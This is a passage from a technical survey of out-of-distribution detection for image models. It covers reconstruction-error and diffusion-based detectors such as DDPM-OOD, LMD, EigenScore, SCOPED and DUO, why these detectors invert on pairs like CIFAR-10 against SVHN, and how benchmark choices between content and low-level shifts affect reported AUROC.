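The damage is limited here if a user who knows nothing about the OOD data sets the two thresholds so that each alone would flag the same share of ID images. To keep false positives at 5%, each threshold can flag 2.5% of ID images. The combined rule then catches at least as many OOD images as the better threshold alone would catch at half the false-positive rate, so the area lost, compared with a perfect AUROC of 1, at most doubles. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the loss is at most 2 × 0.064, so the rule's AUROC would be at least about 0.87.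 That is lower than 0.936 but far better than 0.063.

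## Scoring inputs by reconstruction error

A detector can also use a generative model without computing a likelihood. It removes part of the information in an input, has the model restore what is missing, and scores the input by how far the result is from the original. A model trained on ID data should restore ID inputs most accurately, because it has only learned to fill gaps with content typical of ID data.

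### Autoencoders

An *autoencoder* has an encoder and a decoder, like a VAE, but maps each image x to a single code instead of a distribution over codes. Training on ID images minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the decoder's output, and the same error then serves as the OOD score. The code is a *bottleneck* because it holds fewer numbers than the image. It can't capture every possible image, so the network learns to encode the ways in which ID images differ from one another. An image that differs in other ways should be reconstructed poorly.

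How well reconstruction error separates ID from OOD images depends heavily on the size of the bottleneck. If it is too small, the network reconstructs even ID images badly, and if it is too large, the network can copy almost any image. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, found no size that worked for every pair of datasets. One of the models they tested was an autoencoder that rebuilds images from a bank of stored patterns. Enlarging the network and the bank raised the AUROC from 0.569 to 0.915 with clothing as ID and handwritten digits as OOD, but lowered it from 0.986 to 0.893 with SVHN as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD.

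Their plain autoencoder also showed the inversion seen with likelihoods. Its AUROC was 0.994 with SVHN as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, but 0.032 with the roles exchanged. Graham and colleagues noticed that these detectors do well when the ID images have simpler textures than the OOD images, and badly when the reverse is true. A network that can reconstruct complex textures such as fur and foliage can also reconstruct a smooth digit on a plain background with little error.

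### Noise as an adjustable bottleneck

In a diffusion model, the size of the bottleneck can change after training. Noise destroys information in an image, and more noise destroys more of it, so the noise level plays the role of the code length. Scoring an image x takes four steps:

1. Pick a noise level t and add noise as in training, which gives xₜ = αₜx + βₜε.
2. Run the trained model on xₜ to get a restored image.
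3. Measure the difference between the restored image and x.
4. Repeat at other noise levels, put the differences on a common scale, and combine them.

At low noise, the model restores nearly any image, but at very high noise almost nothing of the input remains, so the model generates a new image from the ID distribution. Graham and colleagues tested intermediate noise levels with a model trained on SVHN with 1,000 levels. The restored house numbers still resembled the originals after noising to level 500 or 600, while restored images from other datasets began to differ from the originals after level 100 and barely resembled them by level 400.

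Their detector, DDPM-OOD, restores each image from 100 evenly spaced noise levels, so it doesn't have to choose one. It compares each restoration with the original in two ways, by squared error and by LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). LPIPS feeds both images to an image-classification network, here AlexNet, and compares the network's internal features instead of the pixels. This gives 200 numbers per image, and the detector converts each into a Z-score by subtracting the mean of the same measurement on held-out ID images and dividing by its standard deviation. The OOD score is the average of the 200 Z-scores.

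*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced another early detector, LMD (Lift, Map, Detect), which hides parts of the image instead of adding noise to all of it. LMD lays an 8-by-8 checkerboard over the image and removes half the squares. The diffusion model then generates an image, and at every denoising step LMD overwrites the visible squares with a suitably noisy copy of the original, so that the model fills the hidden squares to match them. LMD does this ten times, swapping hidden and visible squares each time, and takes the median LPIPS distance as the score. When one large square in the middle was hidden instead of the checkerboard, the AUROC for MNIST digits against handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) fell from 0.984 to below 0.5, because too little of the image remained to guide the restoration.

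Both detectors depend heavily on how they measure the difference. Liu and colleagues compared four measures:

| Difference measure | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | KMNIST vs MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.548 | 0.155 | 0.835 |
| SSIM (local brightness, contrast and structure) | 0.624 | 0.329 | 0.922 |
| LPIPS | 0.607 | 0.992 | 0.978 |
| SimCLRv2 (features learned without labels) | 0.713 | 0.970 | 0.920 |

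The first dataset in each heading is in-distribution. In the SVHN column, the AUROC rises from 0.155 in the first row to 0.992 in the third, with the same diffusion model and the same kind of restoration. DDPM-OOD's AUROC on this pair rises similarly, from 0.402 with squared error alone to 0.985 with LPIPS alone and 0.979 with both. Using many noise levels instead of one helped far less, raising the AUROC with squared error from 0.378 to 0.402.

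The diffusion model restores SVHN's house numbers well by squared error, the measure it was trained on. The high AUROC against SVHN comes from AlexNet's features, which reveal a difference that squared error misses. AlexNet learned those features from other photographs, so the detector relies partly on information from outside the ID data. LPIPS can also do worse than squared error. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CelebA as OOD, Graham and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.703 with squared error and 0.505 with LPIPS.

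This sensitivity also makes published numbers hard to compare. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) lists an AUROC of 0.390 for DDPM-OOD on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a figure taken from an earlier comparison. The figure in the original DDPM-OOD paper is 0.979. The lower figure is close to what squared error alone achieves, which may explain the gap, but different trained models or image resizing could also have caused it.

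### Why the OOD data can be easier to reconstruct

Javid and colleagues proved that this failure of squared error can occur even with a perfectly trained model. In their proof, they split the difference in average error between OOD and ID data into two parts.

Fix a noise level t. Let E_id and E_ood stand for averages over random images from the ID and OOD distributions, together with the random noise added to them. The best possible denoiser for ID data is

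D_id(xₜ) = E_id[x | xₜ]

This is the average of all the clean ID images that could have produced the noisy image xₜ, weighted by how probable each is. No other function has a lower expected squared error on ID data, so training pushes the network towards it. Let D_ood be the corresponding best denoiser for OOD data. A detector has no access to D_ood, but the derivation needs it as a reference. Three quantities follow:

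- V_id = E_id‖x − D_id(xₜ)‖² is the error that remains when the best ID denoiser restores ID images.
- V_ood = E_ood‖x − D_ood(xₜ)‖² is the error that remains when the best OOD denoiser restores OOD images.
- M = E_ood‖D_ood(xₜ) − D_id(xₜ)‖² measures how much the two denoisers disagree on noisy OOD images.

A detector applies the ID denoiser to everything, so its error on an OOD image is x − D_id(xₜ). We can route this error through the other denoiser:

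x − D_id(xₜ) = [x − D_ood(xₜ)] + [D_ood(xₜ) − D_id(xₜ)]

The squared length of a sum is the sum of the two squared lengths plus a cross term, which is twice the dot product of the two brackets. The cross term averages to zero for any fixed noisy image xₜ. The second bracket is constant once xₜ is fixed, because both denoisers depend only on xₜ. The first bracket still varies, since several clean OOD images could have produced xₜ, but it averages to zero because D_ood(xₜ) is by definition the average of those images.

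A single pixel shows the cancellation. Suppose the clean OOD value behind a noisy pixel is 2 or 4 with equal probability, so D_ood outputs 3, while D_id outputs 7. The squared errors of D_id are 25 and 9, which average 17. This is the sum of 1, the average squared error of D_ood, and 16, the squared difference between the two outputs.

The expected error of the ID denoiser on OOD data is therefore V_ood + M. Subtracting its expected error on ID data gives the decomposition:

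gap(t) = (V_ood − V_id) + M

A reconstruction score needs this gap to be positive. The mismatch term M is never negative, so it always helps. It can be written as

M = (βₜ⁴/αₜ²) · E_ood‖∇log p_id,t(xₜ) − ∇log p_ood,t(xₜ)‖²

where p_id,t and p_ood,t are the densities of noisy ID and OOD images. M grows as the two log-densities slope in more different directions at the places where noisy OOD images lie. The difference V_ood − V_id can have either sign, because it only compares how easy each dataset is to denoise by a model made for it. If OOD images are so much easier that V_id − V_ood exceeds M, the ID denoiser restores them more accurately than its own training data.

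A detector based on reconstruction error compares how well one model restores house numbers and photographs, and photographs are harder for any model to restore. The usual intuition overlooks this difference in difficulty. It considers only that a model trained on photographs restores house numbers less well than a model trained on house numbers.

### The Gaussian example

The decomposition is easiest to check when both distributions are Gaussian with the same mean, as in the example from Javid and colleagues. We can reuse the distributions from the discussion of likelihood, where each of the 3,072 numbers in an input has a standard deviation of 1 for ID data and 0.9 for OOD data. Let αₜ² = βₜ² = ½, so that image and noise have equal weight.

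The best ID denoiser is then D_id(xₜ) = αₜxₜ. Averaged over the noise, it returns αₜ²x = x/2, so it shrinks every input halfway towards the mean. This shrinkage costs ‖x‖²/4 in squared error. The noise that survives adds another 3,072/4 = 768, whatever the input is. The score is

s(x) = ‖x‖²/4 + 768

As before, ‖x‖² averages 3,072 for ID inputs and about 2,488 for OOD inputs, which gives expected errors of 1,536 and about 1,390. The OOD inputs come out better because they are closer to the mean and lose less when the denoiser shrinks them. In the terms of the decomposition:

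| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| V_id | 1,536.0 |
| V_ood | 1,374.8 |
| Denoising advantage of the OOD data, V_id − V_ood | 161.2 |
| Mismatch, M | 15.3 |
| Gap, M minus the advantage | −145.9 |

The mismatch offsets less than a tenth of the advantage. The reconstruction-error score and the negative log-likelihood both depend only on ‖x‖² and increase with it, so they rank all inputs identically, and the AUROC is again about 3 × 10⁻⁹.

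Changing the noise level would not help. If αₜ² + βₜ² = 1, as is common, the gap at any level is −0.19 × 3,072 × βₜ⁴, which is negative whenever there is any noise. Summing Z-scores from a hundred levels would not help either, because the ranking is wrong at each one. Javid and colleagues show that the gap is negative at every noise level whenever the OOD Gaussian has no more variance than the ID Gaussian in any direction and less in at least one. If the OOD Gaussian instead has the same variances in rotated directions, the gap is never negative.

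### The two-sheet example

In a second example from Javid and colleagues, the noise level determines whether ID or OOD inputs rank higher. The ID inputs lie on two parallel sheets, half at height −1 and half at height +1. The OOD inputs lie on a third sheet halfway between them, at height 0, and vary along it exactly as the ID inputs vary along theirs.

When the noise is heavy compared with the distance between the sheets, a noisy input could have come from either ID sheet. The denoiser's best guess is the average of the two possibilities, which is near height 0. The reconstruction error is therefore about 1 for every ID input and almost 0 for every OOD input, even though the denoiser was trained on no data at height 0. When the noise is light, a noisy ID input stays closer to its original sheet than to the other, and the denoiser returns it there. The denoiser also moves OOD inputs to one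 of the two sheets, which gives them an error of about 1, so they now correctly score higher than ID inputs.

Something similar happens for any pair of datasets at the highest noise levels, where xₜ contains no information about x. The best denoiser then returns the average ID image for every input, so the score becomes the squared distance between x and that average. Images of house numbers vary less around their mean than CIFAR-10 photographs do, so they tend to get low scores, as in-distribution images should.

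### The decomposition on trained denoisers

Real networks only approximate the best denoiser, so Javid and colleagues checked whether the same mechanism explains the failure on SVHN. They compared denoisers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with one trained on SVHN, which they used only for this analysis. They estimated V_id from the error of each CIFAR denoiser on its own dataset and V_ood from the error of the SVHN denoiser on SVHN. They estimated M by giving the same noisy SVHN images to each CIFAR denoiser and the SVHN denoiser and measuring the squared difference between their outputs.

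SVHN was much easier to denoise than either CIFAR dataset. The mismatch term offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage, depending on the noise level and the ID dataset, so SVHN had the lower reconstruction error in every case. A difference in average error doesn't determine the AUROC, but here the AUROC is consistent with it. Reconstruction error alone had an AUROC of 0.148 against SVHN with CIFAR-10 as ID and 0.122 with CIFAR-100 as ID.

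The decomposition also held fairly closely for the trained networks. The cross term is exactly zero only when D_ood is perfect, so V_ood − V_id + M can differ from the observed gap for real networks. The difference was at most 1.3% at low noise (βₜ/αₜ up to 0.34) and at most 8.3% overall, so poor training is unlikely to have caused the inversion.

The experiment covers two pairs chosen because they had the strongest inversion in the benchmark, so it does not show that reconstruction usually fails. With SVHN as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the same score had an AUROC of 0.993, because the OOD data were harder to denoise than the ID data and both terms shifted the score in the same direction.

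### Posterior covariance

Newer detectors keep the diffusion model but read something other than the size of the error from it. The detector in *EigenScore* measures how uncertain the clean image is once the noisy image is known. In the two-sheet example, a noisy input at height 0 leaves the height of the clean image wide open, while an input near one sheet leaves little doubt. The covariance matrix of the clean image given xₜ describes this uncertainty in every direction, and an identity due to Miyasawa connects it to the denoiser:

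Cov_id[x | xₜ] = (βₜ²/αₜ) · ∂D_id(xₜ)/∂xₜ

The derivative on the right measures how much the restored image changes when the noisy image changes slightly. The full matrix would have 3,072 × 3,072 entries, so the detector estimates only its largest eigenvalues, which are the variances along the most uncertain directions. It adds a small step in some direction to the noisy image, separately subtracts the same step from it, and compares the two restored images. It uses their difference to choose the next direction, and after a few rounds the directions converge to those with the largest eigenvalues. The detector sums the top eigenvalues (usually three) at each noise level, standardises the sums with ID statistics and adds them up.

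This score assumes that the covariance is larger for OOD inputs, which *EigenScore* presents as guaranteed but does not prove. Its first proposition compares two denoisers on the same data and correctly concludes that the one made for another distribution does worse. The detector needs a comparison of one denoiser on two datasets, which the decomposition above shows can go either way. The paper's illustration has the same gap, because it applies a model trained on faces and a model trained on CIFAR-100 to the same face.

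The Gaussian example is a counterexample. In it, D_id(xₜ) = αₜxₜ, so the derivative and the covariance are the same for every input. All ID and OOD inputs therefore get the same score, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. This is higher than the near-zero AUROC of the reconstruction error, but no better than chance.

In the two-sheet example, the covariance score works better than reconstruction error. Noisy OOD inputs fall near height 0 more often than noisy ID inputs, so their average uncertainty is higher at every noise level between the extremes. Javid and colleagues show that if the detector averages over enough noise, and the direction between the sheets is among the leading ones, the AUROC is 1 even where reconstruction error ranks OOD inputs as more familiar than ID inputs. Moving the OOD sheet to height 3 reverses the result. Inputs there are even less ambiguous than ID inputs, because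 the upper sheet is their only plausible source, so the covariance score ranks them as more familiar. Reconstruction error detects them easily, since the denoiser never returns a height above 1.

Measurements on images also show that the ordering is not guaranteed. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CelebA as OOD, *EigenScore* reports an AUROC of 0.448 when the detector uses the same five noise levels for all pairs. The AUROC for this pair is 0.700 in the paper's main results, which use a validation set to choose the noise levels and averaging method. At the fixed settings, the score still averages 0.834 over twelve pairs, compared with 0.652 for squared error.

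### Slope and curvature

Barkley and colleagues wanted a cheaper score. Javid and colleagues measured about 7,000 network evaluations per image for the covariance method and 10,000 for LMD, which took over three minutes per image. The SCOPED detector needs two ordinary evaluations and two derivative calculations of similar cost. It compares how steep the log-density is at a point with how sharply it curves there:

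T(x) = ‖∇log p(x)‖² / κ(x), where κ(x) = −Tr ∇²log p(x)

Under standard conditions, the numerator and denominator of T(x) have the same average over data drawn from p. In high dimensions, both should stay close to that average, so T(x) should be near 1 for typical inputs. A diffusion model gives the slope directly, and an estimate using random vectors gives the curvature without computing the full matrix.

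For the ID distribution in the Gaussian example, T(x) = ‖x‖²/3,072. T averages 1 for ID inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.026, and 0.81 for OOD inputs. Raw values of T aren't comparable between datasets, so the detector fits a smooth density to T on ID data and flags inputs whose T is rare under that density. Because it flags values that are too low as well as too high, it separates the two Gaussians almost perfectly.

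SCOPED is therefore similar to the two-sided likelihood test and misses the same kind of OOD input. The flat grey squares with the same lengths as the ID vectors also have the same values of T, so the AUROC against them is 0.5. The score can detect OOD inputs only if their balance of slope and curvature differs from that of ID inputs, and a change of content need not affect that balance.

The image experiments also depart from this theory. Barkley and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on CelebA for every test, whichever dataset counted as ID. When CIFAR-10 is the ID data, p is still a density of faces, so there is no reason to expect T to be near 1 for CIFAR-10 images. The detector can still work if the ID and OOD datasets happen to have different values of T under the face model.

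The detector scores each input at two noise levels, chosen without OOD data, and keeps the larger score. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, its AUROC was 0.477. Choosing the single best noise level for that pair in hindsight would have given 0.768. Barkley and colleagues label the 0.768 an oracle result and leave it out of their comparison with other methods.

### Sensitivity of intermediate features

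Javid and colleagues propose DUO, a detector that supplements the reconstruction error with a measurement taken inside the network. It steps the noisy image back and forth along 32 random directions and records how the activations of one intermediate layer respond. The sensitivity score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of the covariance of these responses, averaged over three noise levels. DUO uses an intermediate layer because later layers can cancel a response before it reaches the output. In the measurements on SVHN, intermediate layers responded more strongly to OOD images than to ID images, while the output responded about equally to both or more weakly to OOD images.

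A one-dimensional example shows why sensitivity can add information. Suppose ID inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, OOD inputs are uniform between 2 and 2.5, and a feature equals x for ID inputs and 2(x − 2) for OOD inputs. The feature's values are then uniform between 0 and 1 for both groups, so no detector that uses only those values can beat guessing. But the feature changes twice as fast with x for OOD inputs, so its squared slope is 1 for ID inputs and 4 for OOD inputs, which separates the two groups perfectly.

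DUO has to choose a layer without seeing OOD data. It rotates and flips the ID images and picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates the altered images from the originals. The altered images also help to set the weight γ in the final score:

S(x) = γ · z_R(x) + (1 − γ) · z_J(x)

Here z_R and z_J are the reconstruction error and the sensitivity, each standardised on ID images. The weight on reconstruction came out at 0.21 for CIFAR-10, 0.32 for CIFAR-100, 0.44 for SVHN and 0.51 for CelebA. The method assumes that a layer which reacts to a rotated ID image will also react to OOD images, and that sensitivity rises rather than falls for them. The separate results show where this holds:

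| ID data | OOD data | Reconstruction only | Sensitivity only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
| Average of 12 pairs | | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 |

Sensitivity corrects the inversion on SVHN, and combining it with reconstruction error works better on average than either score alone. On the faces, however, the chosen layer does no better than guessing, and the combined score does worse than reconstruction error alone.

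Javid and colleagues also ran a diagnostic version that used real OOD images, mostly from CelebA, to choose the layer and noise levels. The average rose from 0.897 to 0.920. All the gain came from the three pairs in which CelebA was also the OOD test set, such as CIFAR-100 against CelebA, which rose from 0.544 to 0.769. The average for the other nine pairs fell slightly. The CelebA validation images therefore helped the detector find faces but did not make it better at detecting unfamiliar images in general.

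All five of these detectors were judged mainly by AUROC. Barkley and colleagues say that they report it because it needs no threshold, and that users can set one from ID data when they deploy the detector. Their main results do not test such a threshold. In the DUO benchmark, each AUROC is computed from 500 ID and 500 OOD images.

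## Choosing test data: changes of content and changes of low-level statistics

An image can differ from the training data in what it shows or in its pixel statistics. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, which has no class for flowers, a photograph of a tulip is a *semantic shift* if its sharpness, contrast and noise match the training photographs. A CIFAR-10 truck with added noise is a *low-level shift*, because only its pixel statistics have changed. A house number from SVHN is both, because it belongs to none of the ten classes and its pixels vary less than those of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Li and colleagues use the wider term *covariate shift* for any change that leaves the correct label the same, such as turning a photograph into a cartoon.

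The usual test takes ID images from one dataset and OOD images from another, so content and low-level statistics change together. Different people collected the datasets, with different cameras, cropping and compression, and researchers often have to shrink one set to match the other. Any of these differences can raise the AUROC.

A detector can therefore get a high AUROC without responding to image content at all. For example, a detector could use only the size of each image's PNG file and treat small files as OOD. The results of Serrà and colleagues imply that it would get an AUROC of 0.923 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. But it would tend to flag a blurred photograph of a truck, which compresses well, and miss a sharp photograph of a tulip.

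### A detector built on pixel correlations

Wang and colleagues showed how far simple pixel statistics can go on the standard dataset pairs. Their linear autocorrelation test, which they call a white noise test, uses only the means and covariances of the pixel values in ID images. It has three steps:

1. Write the image as a sequence of 3,072 numbers, row by row. Predict each number from the earlier ones with the linear formula that best fits ID images, and keep the prediction errors, scaled to have variance 1 on ID data.
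2. Multiply each error by the error at the same position one row down, and average the products. This gives ρ₁, the correlation between errors one row apart. Do the same for errors two rows apart, three rows apart and so on up to twelve.
3. Compute Q = 3,072 · (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ₁₂²). A higher Q means that the image is more likely to be OOD.

For ID images, the errors are uncorrelated on average, because the formula uses every linear relationship between the pixels. If an image has different statistics, the formula misses some of these relationships, and errors in nearby rows remain correlated. Even a weak correlation raises Q substantially. If the errors were independent Gaussian noise, Q would average about 12, with a standard deviation of about 5. A correlation of only 0.1 between errors one row apart would add about 31.

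This procedure does not represent objects or shapes, yet its AUROC is 0.95 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.99 for CelebA against SVHN. The table compares it with two versions that use deep networks. One takes its prediction errors from an autoregressive model. The other subtracts a VAE's reconstruction from the image, then applies the linear formula to what remains.

| ID data | OOD data | Linear only | With autoregressive model | With VAE |
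|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | Part of CIFAR-100 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

Over the first six pairs, the linear test averages 0.90 and the version with an autoregressive network averages 0.84. These results mean that an AUROC of 0.95 against SVHN is no evidence that a detector responds to content, though they don't prove that other detectors rely on pixel correlations.

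The last row comes from a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built to separate content from texture. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were drawn from the same collection of photographs, so their low-level statistics are similar. Both also contain animals and vehicles, so Wang and colleagues removed 11 of CIFAR-100's 20 groups of classes, which left subjects such as flowers, furniture and trees.

On this pair the linear test falls to 0.60, and the plain likelihood of the autoregressive model gets 0.49. The VAE version gets 0.84, although it had done much worse than the linear test against SVHN. A researcher who chose between these two detectors by their SVHN results would pick the linear test, which is much worse at detecting new content.

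For a second benchmark, Wang and colleagues used BigGAN, an image generator that takes a class label as input. Given an equal mixture of two labels, it produces images that blend both classes. They used the blends as ID data and images of the two pure classes as OOD data. They paired classes with similar backgrounds: sea snakes with electric rays, buses with vending machines, and elephants with magpies.

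The linear test had AUROCs of 0.61, 0.76 and 0.62 on these three pairs. The 0.76 suggests that buses and vending machines still differed from their blends in low-level statistics, despite the careful choice of classes. The best results by any method were 0.69, 0.81 and 0.93. They came from three different combinations of model and score, none of which was the VAE version that had done best on the CIFAR pair. Wang and colleagues conclude that detectors may have to be designed for particular problems, using what is known about the likely OOD inputs.

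### Twelve dataset pairs and their average

Many papers report an average over several pairs, which looks safer than a single result. The benchmark by Javid and colleagues tests 13 detectors on 12 pairs. The table shows three of the diffusion-based detectors and, in the last column, the highest AUROC any of the 13 reached on each pair.

| ID data | OOD data | DDPM-OOD | EigenScore | DUO | Best of 13 |
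|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.922 | 0.965 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.928 | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.992 | 0.888 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.963 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.810 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.642 | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.935 |
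| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.870 | 0.661 | 0.839 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.427 | 0.544 | 0.887 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.642 | 0.657 | 0.657 |
| Average | | 0.817 | 0.838 | 0.897 | |

OOD inputs are easier to detect when the ID dataset is narrow. If the model has learned only faces or only house numbers, almost any other photograph stands out. DUO averages 0.998 over the first six pairs, which have narrow ID data of this kind, and 0.796 over the last six, where the ID data are photographs of many kinds of object. Its overall average of 0.897 doesn't describe either group well.

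The two pairs that match CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 come closest to isolating a change of content. With CIFAR-10 as ID, DDPM-OOD's AUROC drops from 0.944 against SVHN to 0.618 against CIFAR-100. Eleven of the 13 detectors score between 0.476 and 0.618 against CIFAR-100, and only EigenScore and DUO do clearly better. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, eight of the 13 fall below 0.5, and the best, DUO, reaches 0.657. These pairs are difficult partly because the two datasets share some content. A pickup truck from CIFAR-100 is hardly new to a model trained on CIFAR-10's trucks, so even an ideal detector of new content would get some of these comparisons wrong.

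A large low-level difference doesn't guarantee success either, as DUO's 0.544 on CIFAR-100 against CelebA shows.

Content has little weight in this average. A detector that responds perfectly to low-level differences and not at all to content would get 1.0 on ten pairs and 0.5 on the two CIFAR pairs. Its average would be 11/12, or 0.917, higher than that of any detector in the benchmark.

DUO leads EigenScore by 0.059 on average. Two-thirds of that lead comes from the three pairs in which SVHN is the OOD set, and less than 2% comes from the two CIFAR pairs. The average lead is therefore almost no evidence about which detector is better at finding new content.

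Two detectors can also have the same average AUROC but do poorly on different dataset pairs. GEPC, which measures how consistently a diffusion model treats rotated and flipped copies of an image, and DiffPath, which scores the path that an image takes through the model's noise levels, both average 0.784. With CelebA as OOD, GEPC gets 0.865 and DiffPath 0.328 when SVHN is ID, but GEPC gets 0.563 and DiffPath 0.887 when CIFAR-100 is ID.

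### Tests that control the shift

The simplest control is a near-OOD pair, whose images have similar low-level statistics and differ mainly in content. Papers often use the term more loosely, for any two datasets with similar subjects. Javid and colleagues count TinyImageNet as near-OOD for both CIFAR datasets because all three contain photographs of everyday objects. DiffPath gets AUROCs of 0.993 and 0.995 against TinyImageNet, but only 0.554 and 0.475 when the two CIFAR datasets are tested against each other.

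The likely reason is that TinyImageNet's larger photographs must be shrunk to fit a CIFAR model, which changes their sharpness. If so, DiffPath detects the resizing rather than the content. It averages 0.754 over the four near-OOD pairs, third among the six detectors compared, but does no better than guessing on the two pairs with the closest pixel statistics.

Human judgement is also a poor guide to how hard it is for a detector to tell two datasets apart. In another experiment by Javid and colleagues, the ID data were photographs of human faces at 256 by 256 pixels. EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.532 against animal faces, and LMD had 0.552 against microscope images. DUO had 0.999 against both.

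*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) takes both its ID and OOD images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Half of the classes are ID and the other half are OOD. Closely related classes are split between the two halves, so that dalmatians are ID and Great Pyrenees dogs are OOD. This benchmark, ImageNet-X, changes the content slightly and keeps the source of the images the same.

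*Full-spectrum* tests add familiar content in a new style and count it as ID, so a detector is penalized for flagging a drawing of a dalmatian as OOD if dalmatians are an ID class. Earlier full-spectrum benchmarks restyled only the ID images and took OOD images from other datasets, so the two groups still differed in style. Noda and colleagues fixed this in ImageNet-FS-X by applying the same class split to three variants of ImageNet: newly collected photographs, artistic renditions, and corrupted images. The renditions, for example, supply 14,755 ID images and 15,245 OOD images. Because each style is about equally common in both groups, a detector that responds only to style should get an AUROC near 0.5.

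Two more full-spectrum tests use images from practical applications. The iWildCam test uses photographs from wildlife cameras, where new species are OOD and familiar species at new camera locations are ID. The FMoW test uses satellite images, where new types of building or land use are OOD and familiar types in later years are ID.

Noda and colleagues tested nine detectors, none of them generative. All use CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match images with captions. The table shows the range of their AUROCs and the results for two of them, NegLabel and NegPrompt. Both compare an image with the ID class names and with extra text that represents OOD content. NegLabel needs no further training, while NegPrompt learns its text from 16 images per class.

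| Test | NegLabel | NegPrompt | Range over nine detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet against easy OOD datasets | 0.948 | 0.927 | 0.904 to 0.948 |
| ImageNet against hard OOD datasets | 0.704 | 0.769 | 0.604 to 0.825 |
| ImageNet-X | 0.722 | 0.810 | 0.674 to 0.810 |
| ImageNet-FS-X | 0.685 | 0.751 | 0.623 to 0.751 |
| iWildCam | 0.787 | 0.576 | 0.576 to 0.787 |
| FMoW | 0.537 | 0.563 | 0.514 to 0.564 |

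Of the nine detectors, NegLabel ranks first on the easy datasets, eighth on ImageNet-X and first on iWildCam. NegPrompt ranks first on ImageNet-X and last on iWildCam. Adding new styles lowered every detector's AUROC by 0.037 to 0.073 but hardly changed their order, so the ranking here depends more on the choice of content than on the added styles. Generative detectors could lose more AUROC when styles are added, because likelihoods and reconstruction errors depend strongly on pixel statistics.

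Graded corruptions let evaluators vary the size of a low-level shift. CIFAR-10-C, for example, contains the CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions, each at five levels of severity. Reporting the AUROC at each level shows how large a change must be before the detector responds.

The earlier Gaussian example, scored by negative log-likelihood, shows what a single level can hide. If we corrupt an ID input by adding independent Gaussian noise to each of its 3,072 numbers, the AUROC depends on the standard deviation of that noise:

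| Standard deviation of added noise | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 |

If we tested only at a noise strength of 0.4, we would think the detector was perfect, but it barely beats guessing at 0.1. The type of corruption matters as much as its strength. If we shrink every number by 2% instead of adding noise, the AUROC falls to 0.13. This shrinking is roughly what a loss of contrast does to an image.

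### Which shifts should count as OOD

A noisy photograph of a truck counts as ID in full-spectrum benchmarks but usually as OOD in tests on CIFAR-10-C. Either label can be right, depending on what the user needs.

Suppose that a test set has equal numbers of four kinds of image: familiar content unaltered, familiar content altered, new content unaltered, and new content altered. Three idealised detectors give a score of 1 when they detect a change and 0 otherwise. One responds only to low-level changes, one only to new content, and one to both. Their AUROCs depend on which images we label as OOD:

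| Detector responds to | Any shift is OOD | Only new content is OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level changes | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| New content | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Either | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The detector that catches every shift is perfect for a user who wants that, but a poor choice for a user who cares only about content, because it raises false alarms on all altered images of familiar content. The first two detectors also have the same score in the first column, although one of them ignores content completely.

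Real detectors show similar differences. In *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, Bhuyan (2026) trained diffusion models on features that pretrained encoders extracted from CIFAR-10 images. With DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, the AUROC was 0.963 against CIFAR-100 and 0.568 against CIFAR-10-C. With ResNet-50, an image-classification network, it was 0.770 against CIFAR-100 and 0.981 against CIFAR-10-C. The score of 0.568 is a failure if the user wants to detect corrupted images, but close to ideal if the detector is meant to ignore them.

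Users can find out which kind of detector they have without any OOD data. Bhuyan blurred ID images, added noise to them, and measured how far their average log-likelihood fell. Ranking the six models by this drop gave the same order as ranking them by AUROC against CIFAR-10-C.

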